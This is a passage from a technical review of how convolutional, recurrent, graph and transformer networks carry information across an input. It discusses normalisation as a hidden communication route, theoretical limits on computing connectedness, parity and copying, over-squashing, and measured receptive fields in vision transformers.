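The criterion also held on simulated genomes, where the network must identify which of two populations each stretch of a chromosome comes from. Enlarging the receptive field gained about 0.37 with no normalisation, per-position statistics or BatchNorm, but only about 0.04 with InstanceNorm or GroupNorm. Tian also spliced together human chromosome 22 sequences from two populations, and on these the gain was 0.018 with pooled statistics and 0.219 without. Those sequences averaged only 0.13 switches, so they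 too lie at the end of the range where the effect is largest. In a transformer, the choice of statistics changed accuracy by at most 0.0025, since attention already spans the sequence.

Statistics that cover only earlier positions can be nearly as useful. Tian tested Conv-TasNet, a network for separating speakers in audio, on the artificial sequences at 0.27 switches. With convolutions reaching 7 positions, its version for live audio scored 0.868, compared with 0.542 for per-position statistics. The live-audio version uses no future input, but it can use past input from outside its receptive field.

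### Removing blocks from a trained network

To find out what a component contributes, researchers often remove it from a trained network and measure the loss in accuracy. Tian compared this with training a new network that never had the component. Removing the blocks that enlarge the receptive field lowered accuracy on the simulated genomes by 0.351, while training without them lowered it by 0.042. The first method therefore overestimated their contribution 8.3-fold on the simulated genomes, and 16.1-fold on the human sequences.

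Networks generally perform worse when a part they were trained with is removed, but this effect alone produced a much smaller discrepancy. At one difficulty level, Tian varied only the normalisation. The two performance drops differed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 when the normalisation didn't use pooled statistics, and by a factor of 9.1 to 9.8 when it did.

Tian's explanation is that removing a block also removes its normalisation layers and so cuts part of the global route. The figures do not isolate this cause, because removal reduced performance by 0.41 to 0.47 under all five kinds of normalisation, whether or not there was a global route to cut. The ratios are large because a new network with pooled statistics, trained without the blocks, recovers nearly all of that performance. Removal therefore clearly gives a misleading estimate of the larger receptive field's value, but it is less clear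 why the trained network fails so badly without those blocks.

### Zero-padding as a position signal

Zero-padding gives a convolution information about position, even though its weights are the same everywhere. If all five inputs are 1, applying two of the three-position convolutions used earlier, one after the other, gives $(5,8,9,8,5)$. The zeros beyond the edges lower the sums near them, so the output depends on the distance to the edge.

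Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for this signal in VGG-16. They froze the trained network and fitted one small convolution to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the network's activations. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.742 with the true positions, compared with 0.012 when the small convolution worked directly from the image. When it used activations from a single stage of the network, the correlation rose from 0.101 for the first stage to 0.657 for the fifth, as one would expect if the signal spreads inward from the edges.

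Without padding, the correlation fell to 0.381. The VGG-16 had been trained with padding, so part of this drop may come from disturbing the network in other ways. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, conclude that a network without padding cannot encode position at all, which is a stronger claim than the remaining correlation suggests.

Padding can provide information about a position's location, but not about the contents of other positions. Each convolution carries this information only a limited distance from the edge, so it may never reach the middle of a long input.

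### Passing messages through the statistics

In *Spooky Action at a Distance*, Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether normalisation can carry the edge signal farther. Their network receives a row of 600 random numbers and must output each one's position on a scale from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The only clue to position is the zero-padding at the two ends. With 32 layers and kernels of size 5, the receptive field extends 64 positions to each side.

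Without normalisation, the network could locate only positions within about 64 positions of either end, and its average output in the middle was 0. It could not have done better, because away from the ends it applies the same function to the same kind of noise at every position. With InstanceNorm, the average output increased steadily along the whole row, although individual outputs varied.

For each layer, the researchers then trained a small nonlinear probe on the activations at single positions. They counted a position as located if the probe's average output there differed significantly from its average at every other position. Without normalisation, the located region grew inward by a constant amount per layer. With InstanceNorm, it grew faster and covered the entire row by the last few layers. With 3.2 million predictions, this test can detect very small differences between averages,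 so it does not show that a probe could accurately locate any single input.

A single broadcast can't explain this result, because a pooled mean has the same value everywhere and so can't by itself distinguish position 200 from position 250. Pfrommer and colleagues propose that the network uses the noise shared by positions with overlapping receptive fields as a kind of address. Suppose the network has computed one position's location from the edge. The activation there can shift the pooled mean in a way that depends on the noise pattern in the overlap. At a second position whose receptive field contains the same pattern, the network can match the shift to that pattern and infer the location. The second position can then pass the information on in a later layer.

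To test this, they ran two sequences of 129 random numbers through the same network, which had to output $-1$ for one and $1$ for the other. The sequences interacted only through shared normalisation statistics, and the end of the first matched the start of the second over a varying number of positions. With little overlap, the network did no better than outputting 0 for both. Once the overlap reached about half the sequence length, it distinguished the sequences almost perfectly.

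The experiment shows that a network can learn to communicate in this way, but the evidence that the network in the localisation task did so is indirect. Under the proposed mechanism, one exchange could locate positions at most $3\times64=192$ from an end. The network located positions 300 away, so it would have needed several exchanges. Pfrommer and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

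In the effect that Tian measured, one layer gives every position the same summary, without needing overlap or depth. The message-passing scheme needs many layers and varied input, but it can deliver different information to different positions. A deep network with pooled normalisation may therefore communicate more information than the statistics of any one layer contain.

The localisation results for other layers agree with the criterion. Dividing GroupNorm's channels into more groups, each with its own mean and standard deviation, let the network locate positions farther from the ends. BatchNorm also let the network locate positions in a shorter row of 250 with batches of four, but the network lost this ability when BatchNorm switched from the current batch's statistics to stored averages.

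Pfrommer and colleagues suggested that BatchNorm networks trained on small batches may also lose accuracy at evaluation because they lose a communication route they had learned to use. Buglakova and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to batch statistics that vary too much for a stored average to represent them. In their images of miniature lab-grown tumours, the score for cell boundaries fell from 0.75 to 0.49 when the network switched to stored averages. A network without normalisation scored 0.72, so the task did not require the communication route, but a network trained with that route could still have come to depend on it.

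### Pooling by design

Some convolutional networks include global pooling on purpose. A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages through a small network, and multiplies each channel by the resulting factor at every position. KataGo, an open-source Go program, takes the mean and maximum of some channels over the board and uses them to compute biases, which it adds to other channels at every point.

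In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a similar component to play Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers, with 3-by-3 kernels and 32 channels, that run three times per move. It also takes the mean and maximum of each channel over the board and feeds a weighted combination of them into the next step. An extra input channel contains ones along the border and zeros inside, so the network receives the position of the edges explicitly.

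Taking the mean and maximum of each of 32 channels over the board gives 64 numbers, whatever the board's size. The mean measures how much of a feature is present, and the maximum shows whether it occurs strongly anywhere. Rearranging the activations over the board changes neither, just as $(1,0,0,0,2)$ and $(2,0,0,0,1)$ have the same mean and standard deviation. Tian therefore expects pooled normalisation to help little on tasks that depend on order, but did not test this. KataGo misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones despite having global pooling.

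Earlier layers can make the summary richer. A channel might respond to a box beside a target, and its mean would then reflect the number of such pairs. A channel that also uses the edge signal might respond only to boxes near the left wall, so its pooled value would carry some information about location. The Sokoban network keeps the full arrangement only in its final stage, where a layer with separate weights for every square takes the whole board as input to choose a move but sends nothing back to the individual squares.

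These routes also affect what we can conclude from a local probe. On the board with two marked squares, a probe in a corner could already use how full its own corner is as a shortcut. After the first pooled normalisation layer, it can use how full the whole board is, so the paired test boards must also have the same number of filled squares.

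## Proofs about which global properties a network can compute

Pooling can give every position the number of filled squares on a board, but two boards with the same number can differ in whether the marked pair is joined. Researchers have proved several limits on what a network can compute even when every part of the input can affect the output. Each proof depends on assumptions about depth, the kind of attention or the size of the vectors, and changing one assumption is often enough to remove the limit.

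### Connectedness as a vote over local detectors

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied a machine that works in two stages. First, a set of detectors $\varphi_i$ each examine part of a black-and-white figure $X$ and output 0 or 1. The machine then adds up the outputs with weights $w_i$ and answers "yes" if

$$S(X)=\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(X)-\theta>0 .$$

In a diameter-limited perceptron, each detector receives input only from a region no wider than a fixed diameter. There is no limit on how powerful the detectors can otherwise be, and Rojas (1996) remarks in *Neural Networks* that each could be a supercomputer.

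Such a machine cannot decide whether a figure is connected, and four figures are enough to prove it. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above the other. A short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar at the left end, and a second link does the same at the right end.

| Left link | Right link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle to top | Middle to top | Bottom bar is separate |
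| Middle to bottom | Middle to top | Connected |
| Middle to top | Middle to bottom | Connected |
| Middle to bottom | Middle to bottom | Top bar is separate |

Make the bars so long that no detector sees both ends. Moving the left link from top to bottom then changes the score by the same amount, $\Delta_1$, wherever the right link is, because the detectors that notice the move can't see the right end. Moving the right link likewise adds a fixed $\Delta_2$. If the first figure scores $S$, the four scores are

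$$S,\qquad S+\Delta_1,\qquad S+\Delta_2,\qquad S+\Delta_1+\Delta_2 .$$

The first score, $S$, must not be positive, and the second and third must be. Each change is therefore larger than $-S$, so the last score is also larger than $-S$ and must be positive. For example, if $S=-1$, each change exceeds 1 and the last figure scores more than 1. The machine therefore classifies it as connected, although its top bar is separate.

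The proof also covers the board with two marked squares. If one marked square is in the middle of the top bar and the other is in the middle of the bottom bar, a chain joins them in the two connected figures and in no others.

The argument holds for every choice of weights, so training cannot help. It applies to a convolutional network that averages its last layer over the image and feeds the averages to a linear classifier, as long as the receptive fields in that layer are shorter than the figure. It also applies to a sum of local probe scores.

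The limit depends on which figures the machine has to handle. On a grid, the number of filled squares, minus the number of adjacent filled pairs, plus the number of filled 2-by-2 blocks, equals the number of separate parts minus the number of holes. Detectors two squares wide can compute this sum, so they can tell one part from several if no figure has a hole. The sum can't separate the four bar figures because it equals 1 for all of them. The disconnected ones have two parts and one hole, and the connected ones have one part and no hole. A test of whether a network can detect connectedness should therefore include figures with holes.

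Minsky and Papert also considered detectors that each read at most $k$ points, located anywhere in the image. Three points are enough for convexity, since a figure fails to be convex exactly when some point outside it lies between two points inside it. Minsky and Papert (1967) had already shown in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that no fixed $k$ is enough for connectedness. Wang's *On Connectedness* gives a lower bound on $k$ of the order of the square root of the number of points. According to the 1969 book, testing connectedness on a 100-by-100 board whose edges wrap around requires some detectors that read many hundreds of points.

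### What depth changes

Rojas overstates the case in concluding that the machine has to process its detectors' outputs sequentially if none of them sees the whole figure. A second nonlinear stage could settle all four figures in parallel by taking one signal from each end of the bars and testing whether the two differ. The difficulty is the number of units needed to do this for every possible figure. The 1967 paper considers machines with two layers of weighted thresholds, in which every first-layer unit can see the whole board. These machines can easily compute parity (whether the number of filled squares is odd), but for connectedness they still need a number of units that grows exponentially.

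In 2000, Wang knew of no general proof for deeper trained networks but expected the limitation to persist. The number of connected patterns grows exponentially with the size of the board, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. This was a prediction about learning and does not follow from the theorem.

Repeated local steps solve the problem. A network can start from one marked square and, at each layer, mark every filled neighbour of a square it has already marked. This procedure, called flood fill, needs only a 3-by-3 convolution at each layer, but one layer for every step along the path. A corridor that winds back and forth across a 30-by-30 board can be 464 squares long and take 463 layers, although the receptive field stretches from corner to corner after 29 layers. The network could avoid the extra layers by storing a map of the whole surroundings in each square's vector,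 but the vectors would then have to grow with the board.

The 1967 paper describes a serial machine that checks connectedness with only slightly more than $2\log_2|R|$ squares of working tape, where $|R|$ is the number of squares on the board. For a board of a million squares, that is about 40 squares of tape. The machine can reread any part of the board as often as necessary. A recurrent network that reads the board only once, row by row, must instead store which squares of the latest row are connected through the squares read so far.

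Wang's own solution combines local connections with one global signal. Each square of the grid has an oscillator coupled to its four neighbours, and a global inhibitor pushes separate groups out of step. Oscillators in connected squares soon oscillate together. The network then counts the separate parts by comparing how often the inhibitor fires with how often a single oscillator does. In a simulation on a 30-by-30 grid, it classed a drawing of a cup as one part and the written word "cup" as three.

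### Parity under attention

Full attention removes the limit on distance, but Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that other limits remain. The simplest case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer.

Hahn first considered hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads, someone who knows the network can set a small share of the input bits so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the rest, however long the string. The bits are set so that some position is certain to get a head's top score, which makes the head ignore every position that could only have scored lower. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few bits, and the same step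 works for the next layer. After this step has been applied to every layer, some free bits no longer affect the output, so flipping one of them changes the parity but not the output.

The method fails when a single symbol can determine the answer. For example, an attention head can check whether a string contains only ones by searching for a zero.

Ordinary transformers use soft attention, which spreads its weight over all positions. If every score lies between $-A$ and $A$, no attention weight in a sequence of length $n$ can exceed $e^{2A}/n$. With a fixed number of layers, changing one earlier bit therefore changes the vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$. A classifier whose slope does not grow with $n$ must then give nearly the same probabilities for strings with an even number of 1s and strings with an odd number. Hahn shows that when the network predicts the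 next symbol for parity, its loss approaches that of guessing from symbol frequencies alone. For nested brackets of two types, the loss stays a fixed amount above the best possible.

Hahn's result for soft attention limits the network's confidence but still allows correct answers with a tiny margin. For example, a small network can compute parity this way. Each position $i$ has a code containing $i/n$, $1/n$ and whether $i$ is even. The first attention layer averages all the bits, so every position receives $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones. The feed-forward part then outputs $1/n$ at position $k$ if $k$ is even, $-1/n$ if it is odd, and 0 at every other position. A second attention layer averages these outputs. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the first average is 0.6, position 3 outputs $-0.2$, and the final average is $-0.04$, which is negative because the number of ones is odd. The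 sign is correct at any length, but the margin is $1/n^2$, or one millionth for 1,000 bits.

Layer normalisation can enlarge such small differences. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) uses it to generate correctly nested brackets of any number of types with two soft-attention layers. The first layer averages $+1$ for each opening bracket and $-1$ for each closing one, which gives the nesting depth divided by the position. The second layer uses the depth to find the opening bracket that the next closing bracket must match. Hahn's bound does not apply, because the slope of the normalisation can grow in proportion to $n$.

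The bound may be too loose to matter at ordinary sequence lengths. With $A=5$, one head can put up to 96% of its weight on a single token out of 1,000, and up to 69% on one out of 10,000. The constructions prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

### Following chains of references

A text may define one name in terms of a second, the second in terms of a third, and so on. *k*-hop lookup is a formal version of the task of following such a chain. Each hop goes from a token to its most recent earlier occurrence and then to the token right after that occurrence. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky prove that transformers can do this with far fewer layers than the one per hop needed to follow the references one at a time.

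In a chain of eight hops, $p_0\to p_1\to\dots\to p_8$, every position initially stores the address of the next one. In each round, every position looks up the position it points to and copies the address stored there.

| | Address at $p_0$ | Address at $p_2$ | Address at $p_4$ | Hops covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $p_1$ | $p_3$ | $p_5$ | 1 |
| Round 1 | $p_2$ | $p_4$ | $p_6$ | 2 |
| Round 2 | $p_4$ | $p_6$ | $p_8$ | 4 |
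| Round 3 | $p_8$ | $p_8$ | $p_8$ | 8 |

An address that would run past the end stays at $p_8$. Three rounds replace the seven further lookups that $p_0$ would otherwise need. Doubling is faster because $p_4$ has already computed its part of the chain by the time $p_0$ uses it. Every position has to do this work because the network has no advance information about which positions will be on the relevant chain.

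The proof gives a depth of $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, which is 5 layers for 8 hops and 11 for 1,000. One head per layer is enough, and the vector dimension does not grow with $k$. The construction works under a causal mask because every hop goes backwards in the text. It would not work directly with sliding-window attention, since an address may lie outside the window.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also argue that the number of layers must grow at least as fast as $\log k$ if the vector dimension times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. This lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computers. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) uses the same approach for graph connectivity and identifies the assumption as the one-cycle versus two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is that parallel machines that each hold only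 a small part of the input need about $\log n$ rounds to tell one ring of $n$ nodes from two rings of $n/2$ nodes. If it is true, a transformer with fewer than about $\log n$ layers can solve connectivity in general only if its vector dimension grows in proportion to the graph's size or it uses more than polynomially many pause tokens, which are blank tokens that add positions for computation.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives explicit figures for connectivity. A transformer with

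$$18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

layers can decide whether a path joins two given vertices in any graph with up to $n$ vertices. The 900 squares of a 30-by-30 board need 38 layers by this formula, compared with up to 463 for flood fill, and doubling the number of squares adds only two. A 32-layer transformer can handle 128 vertices. These figures are upper bounds, since a better construction might need fewer layers. The proof uses some heads with a causal mask and some without, whereas standard language models have only causal heads.

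### Copying through a fixed-size state

Recurrent networks have nearly the opposite strengths to transformers. Hahn points out that a recurrent network can compute the parity of a string of any length by flipping one bit of its state whenever it reads a 1. Copying is much harder, because the state has to hold the whole string. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while the fixed-size state limits what recurrent and state-space models can copy.

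The limit follows from counting. A state of $b$ bits can take $2^b$ values, and there are $D^n$ strings of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $D$. If $D^n$ is larger than $2^b$, at least two strings must leave the network in the same state. The network produces its copy from the state alone, so it gives the same output for both and gets at least one of them wrong. For random strings, the probability of a perfect copy is at most

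$$\frac{2^b}{D^n}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, each random token carries about 15 bits. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 4,379 such tokens, and every further token divides the best possible success rate by 32,000. A state of a million such numbers can hold about 1.07 million tokens.

A transformer avoids the limit by keeping a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. To copy a string, it can find where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then write the token that follows them. Identifying one of a million positions takes only 20 bits, so small vectors are enough for very long strings. Repeated passages make copying harder because the last few tokens then match more than one place.

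Jelassi and colleagues found that transformers learned synthetic copying tasks more efficiently than fixed-state models and generalised better. Among pretrained language models, transformers were also far better at copying and retrieving information from the context. Jelassi and colleagues interpret the proof and experiments as evidence of a fundamental gap between the two architectures. But the proof explains a failure only when the text nearly fills the state. If a model fails on a text much shorter than its state can hold, the cause must be how it learned to store and retrieve tokens.

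The limit also depends on the order of the prompt, because a model that reads the question before the text only has to store what it needs to answer it. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so the same state can hold more of it. The counting argument doesn't apply to hybrid models, because their full-attention layers keep keys and values for the whole text. It still applies to a model that uses only sliding-window attention, since its stored state has a fixed size.

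### Over-squashing in graph networks

The same counting applies to any vector that has to summarise many others. Alon and Yahav (2020) introduced the term over-squashing for this problem in graph networks, in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*. A node with $k$ neighbours can depend on as many as $k^l$ nodes after $l$ layers (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks*, 2025), so with three neighbours per node it can depend on up to 59,049 after ten layers. A recurrent state has to absorb one more input at each step.

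Suppose the graph is a binary tree in which every leaf holds 8 bits, and the vector at the root has 64 numbers of 16 bits each, or 1,024 bits. A tree with seven levels below the root has 128 leaves, which fill the vector exactly. An eighth level would double the data to 2,048 bits, more than the vector can hold. On a board, the number of squares within reach grows only quadratically with the number of layers, and the same vector could hold one bit for every square up to 15 steps away. The vector runs out of room only if the task needs all those bits separately. A count of the filled squares, for example, fits into a few bits.

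Alon and Yahav found that common graph networks could not fit long-range signals even in the training data, which rules out poor generalisation as the cause. GCN and GIN, which treat all incoming edges equally, were affected more than GAT, which uses attention, and GGNN, which uses gates. Removing the bottleneck from existing models improved their results without further tuning.

Later papers often use "over-squashing" to mean weak influence between nodes, as measured by derivatives, rather than a lack of room. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, prove that edges with negative curvature, by a measure they define, cause this weak influence. A typical example is a single edge joining two dense clusters. Suppose each cluster has 50 nodes, each node is connected to itself and to all the others in its cluster, and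 every node averages its neighbours. After three layers, a node's influence on another in its own cluster is about 1/50. Its influence on a node in the other cluster is 1/130,050 if neither node is an endpoint of the joining edge, because all information between the clusters must cross that edge. Topping and colleagues propose rewiring the graph around such edges.

Large weights can amplify a weak influence, but nothing can recover bits that did not fit through the bottleneck. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers have defined over-squashing in several ways and argues that it probably matters little in practice. Its experiments, unlike Alon and Yahav's, found no consistent gain in accuracy from reducing over-squashing. The counting argument still holds, but a wider bottleneck would not help on a benchmark whose answers depend mainly on nearby nodes. Rewiring can also discard useful information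 about which nodes were originally connected.

### How long inputs collapse in a causal transformer

Although full attention has no bridges of this kind, a language model predicts the next token from only the vector at the last position, so everything relevant has to end up there. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) traces language models' failures on simple copying and counting tasks to this vector. It describes two problems, over-squashing and representational collapse, in which different inputs produce nearly the same final vector.

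Over-squashing affects some tokens more than others, because the causal mask gives them different numbers of routes to the last position. With three layers and 100 tokens, the first token has 5,050 routes, the second-to-last has 3 and the last has 1. Residual connections partly offset this by carrying the last token's content forward directly.

A model that attends equally to all tokens and has no position codes shows how collapse happens. Give it a string of $n$ ones followed by a zero. The average at the last position is $n/(n+1)$, and one more 1 in the string changes it by

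$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

For 100 and 101 ones, the averages are 0.990099 and 0.990196. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 1/256. Both averages round to 253/256, so the last position holds the same vector for both strings. Later layers help little because the vectors they average are also nearly the same in both cases, so the model can no longer count the ones reliably.

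The gap shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$, so it falls below one step of bfloat16 at around 16 ones. In a 32-bit format, with steps of $2^{-24}$, this happens at around 4,096 ones. Position codes or a head that singles out one token can keep the two strings apart if the difference they make survives rounding. Barbero and colleagues measured both problems in practice and proposed simple remedies. Long repetitive inputs are most prone to collapse because one more copy of the same token barely changes an average.

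## Measured reach in trained vision networks

Proofs and constructions concern what a network could do with suitable weights. To find out which parts of an image a trained network uses, researchers mostly measure its effective receptive field, which is computed from gradients, or its attention distance, which is computed from attention weights. These two measurements can give opposite impressions of the same network.

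### Gradients and attention distances

In trained vision networks, researchers usually measure the effective field of the position at the centre of a layer and average the gradients over many images. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, spell this out for vision transformers. If $y_n$ is the last layer's vector for the central patch, with $D$ entries, they compute

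$$Y=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}y_{n,d},\qquad R=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x_c}\right),$$

where $S$ is a set of images and $x_c$ is one of an image's $C$ colour channels. The result $R$ has one value per pixel. They average over images because the gradient for one image depends heavily on that image, and the ReLU removes negative values before they can cancel positive ones. Raghu and colleagues take absolute values instead. A pixel that only ever lowers $Y$ has no influence by the first method and plenty by the second, so two papers can publish different maps of one network.

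A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a particular input, so it can fail to show the joint dependence that integration requires. Suppose a unit reads a row of five positions, each holding 0 or 1, and computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_5-1.5)$, which is positive only if both ends hold a 1. When position 1 holds a 1 and position 5 holds a 0, both derivatives are zero, although changing position 5 to 1 would raise the output to 0.5. Averaging gradients over inputs reveals the dependence only if enough of the inputs have a 1 at both ends.

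A trained network can ignore its input even when its architecture can reach all of it. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) compares nine models of one-dimensional signals. On a sawtooth wave, five of them learned to output the average of the data whatever the input was, so their gradients were zero everywhere. Some of these five had architectures that could reach the whole signal.

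Attention distance needs no gradients. For a head with weights $a_{ij}$ on $N$ patches, it is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{ij}\,\delta(i,j),$$

where $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between patches $i$ and $j$. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, leave out the CLS token, which has no location, and divide distances by the diagonal of the grid. On their 8-by-8 grid, a head that always attends to the patch next door scores 0.10, and one that attends equally to all patches scores 0.42.

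A head can put most of its attention weight on a distant patch but get almost nothing from it if the patch's value vector is close to zero. Attention distance also leaves out the residual connection, which adds each patch's own content separately from the attention weights. Finally, it describes a single layer, although the vectors a head receives may already contain information from far away.

### Attention distance and training

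Most later work starts from Raghu and colleagues' 2021 comparison of two ResNets and four vision transformers. The transformers ranged from ViT-B/32 (the base size, with 32-pixel patches) to ViT-L/16 (large) and ViT-H/14 (huge). Most of the analysis concerns networks trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, with networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images for comparison.

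"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" (Raghu et al., 2021) measured each head's attention distance, averaged over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers of the JFT-trained transformers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image, whereas early ResNet layers cannot use information from the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads attended globally. In the first block, the outputs of the most local heads most closely resembled the activations of early ResNet layers, and the resemblance fell steadily as heads with longer attention distances were included.

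When trained only on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 did not develop local heads in their early layers, and they were much less accurate than when trained on more data. ViT-B/32 did develop local heads and performed about equally well with either dataset. The amount of data a transformer needs before it attends locally therefore seems to depend on the model. Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information early is important for strong performance. Their comparison can't establish this, because more data could improve accuracy and produce local heads independently.

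Santiago Toledo and Martínez varied how they presented the same training data. They trained a small transformer with 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel images in 100 classes, and tested all combinations of three techniques. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment distorts the shapes and colours of images, and label smoothing makes the target labels less certain. The table lists the distance of the most local head in each network for six of the eight combinations.

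| Training | Accuracy | Smallest attention distance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

Santiago Toledo and Martínez reason that CutMix forces the network to classify from parts of an image, which favours attention heads that work locally. AutoAugment alone improved accuracy just as much but hardly changed locality, so at least some gains in accuracy don't depend on local attention.

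On this grid, the smallest distance of 0.008 is about 0.08 patch widths. The nearest other patch is a full width away, so the head must keep at least about 92% of its weight on the patch it started from and barely mixes information between patches. The three techniques together had a much weaker effect on the other two datasets, lowering the smallest distance from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the network reached 0.210 without CutMix. Each condition had a single training run, so it is hard to tell how much of the sharp split on CIFAR-100 would recur.

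### How global a vision transformer is

Raghu and colleagues also measured effective fields, using 32 images. The ResNet's fields were highly local and grew gradually with depth. The vision transformers' fields were larger in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through, but the central patch stood out strongly at every depth. It no longer dominated when they measured the output of the later attention layers before the residual connection added the earlier vector back. Attention was collecting information from the entire image, and the residual connection kept each position strongly dependent on its own patch.

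*Are ViTs as global as we think?* (Huang, Kotar and colleagues, 2024) compared ResNet50 and VGG with a ViT and DINO, a vision transformer that learns without labels, to find out why convolutional networks and vision transformers predict activity in the visual cortex about equally well. In an untrained transformer, the output of attention drew evenly on the whole image, apart from the central patch. After training, it favoured the area around that patch, and the receptive fields grew with depth roughly as they do in a convolutional network. Training thus had the opposite effect to the one Luo and colleagues found in convolutional networks, where it widens the receptive field.

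Huang and colleagues summarise a gradient map $M$ by

$$\frac{1}{M_{\max}}\int_0^R r\,E_r[M]\,dr,$$

where $E_r[M]$ is the average gradient at distance $r$ from the centre. Dividing by the peak makes any field with one bright patch count as small. Suppose that, on a 14-by-14 grid, the pixels of the central patch have ten times the gradient of all the others. The patch stands out clearly on a map, yet it holds only 5% of the total. The same transformer is local if one asks which patch matters most, and global if one asks where most of the influence comes from.

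Kim and colleagues found that the width of the field comes largely from training. Larger transformers had wider fields after training, but before training, size made no difference. The preference for nearby patches is learned too. When the team reset a trained network's position codes to random values, adjacent patches no longer contributed more than distant ones.

Some of Kim and colleagues' transformers add a learned number to each attention score, depending on the relative location of the two patches. After training, these numbers resembled a two-dimensional Gaussian in most of the first ten layers but showed no pattern in the last two. When they built in a Gaussian preference from the start, accuracy on ImageNet rose by at most 0.15 percentage points, which suggests that networks trained on ImageNet learn most of what they need without it. On a smaller dataset of car models, accuracy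 rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

### Local heads with distant effects

Several short steps can carry information farther than any single head's attention distance suggests. Yang, Liu and Nie tested this in *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) using V-JEPA, a video transformer with 384 heads that learns by predicting features of hidden parts of a video. They kept either the half of the heads with the shortest attention distances or the half with the longest, and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. They then made a small change to the central token and measured the response at the 52 tokens along the edge of the 14-by-14 grid.

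In the early layers, the long-distance heads produced the stronger response at the edge, as expected. In deeper layers, the short-distance heads gradually overtook them. Ranking heads by attention distance therefore gives the wrong order for their effect on distant tokens. However, part of the reversal may have little to do with distance, because the network with only long-distance heads responded more weakly overall.

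The short-distance heads also mattered for accuracy. Disabling the most local quarter of heads lowered accuracy by 43.6 percentage points on a task with ten actions, compared with 34.3 for the quarter that ranked as most important individually. This experiment has the same weakness as Tian's removal experiments, since a network trained without those heads might have lost less accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then restored the most local heads with fixed weights that depended only on the relative location of two tokens in space and time, as in a convolution. This recovered 56% of the loss, or about 24 points. For the quarter of heads most local in time, it recovered 75% of the loss. A convolution could therefore do much of what these attention heads do.

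### The high-contribution area ratio

The high-contribution area ratio allows receptive fields to be compared numerically. It is the area of the smallest rectangle that contains a given share of the total gradient, divided by the area of the image. If every pixel had the same influence, a rectangle with 50% of the gradient would cover 50% of the image. The ratio gets smaller as influence concentrates around the centre.

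*FFNet* (Yun, Lee and Ro, 2024) measured how much each pixel influenced the centre of the last layer in five image classifiers, including the paper's own convolutional design. The measurements used 50 ImageNet images enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Network | Mixing | Area for 20% | Area for 50% | Area for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.0% | 3.6% | 41.4% |
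| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | 2.2% | 7.9% | 64.6% |
| FastViT-MA36 | Convolution and global attention | 1.6% | 10.0% | 97.5% |
| DeiT-B | Global attention | 3.7% | 24.5% | 98.3% |
| FFNet-3 | Convolution | 15.5% | 40.9% | 98.6% |

A convolutional network has the widest field, and a network that uses attention has the narrowest. Swin is local by design because each attention layer works within small windows. DeiT can connect any two patches in every layer, yet half of its influence comes from a smaller area than in FFNet-3. We therefore can't equate convolution with a local field and attention with a global one in trained networks, even though we can for a single layer.

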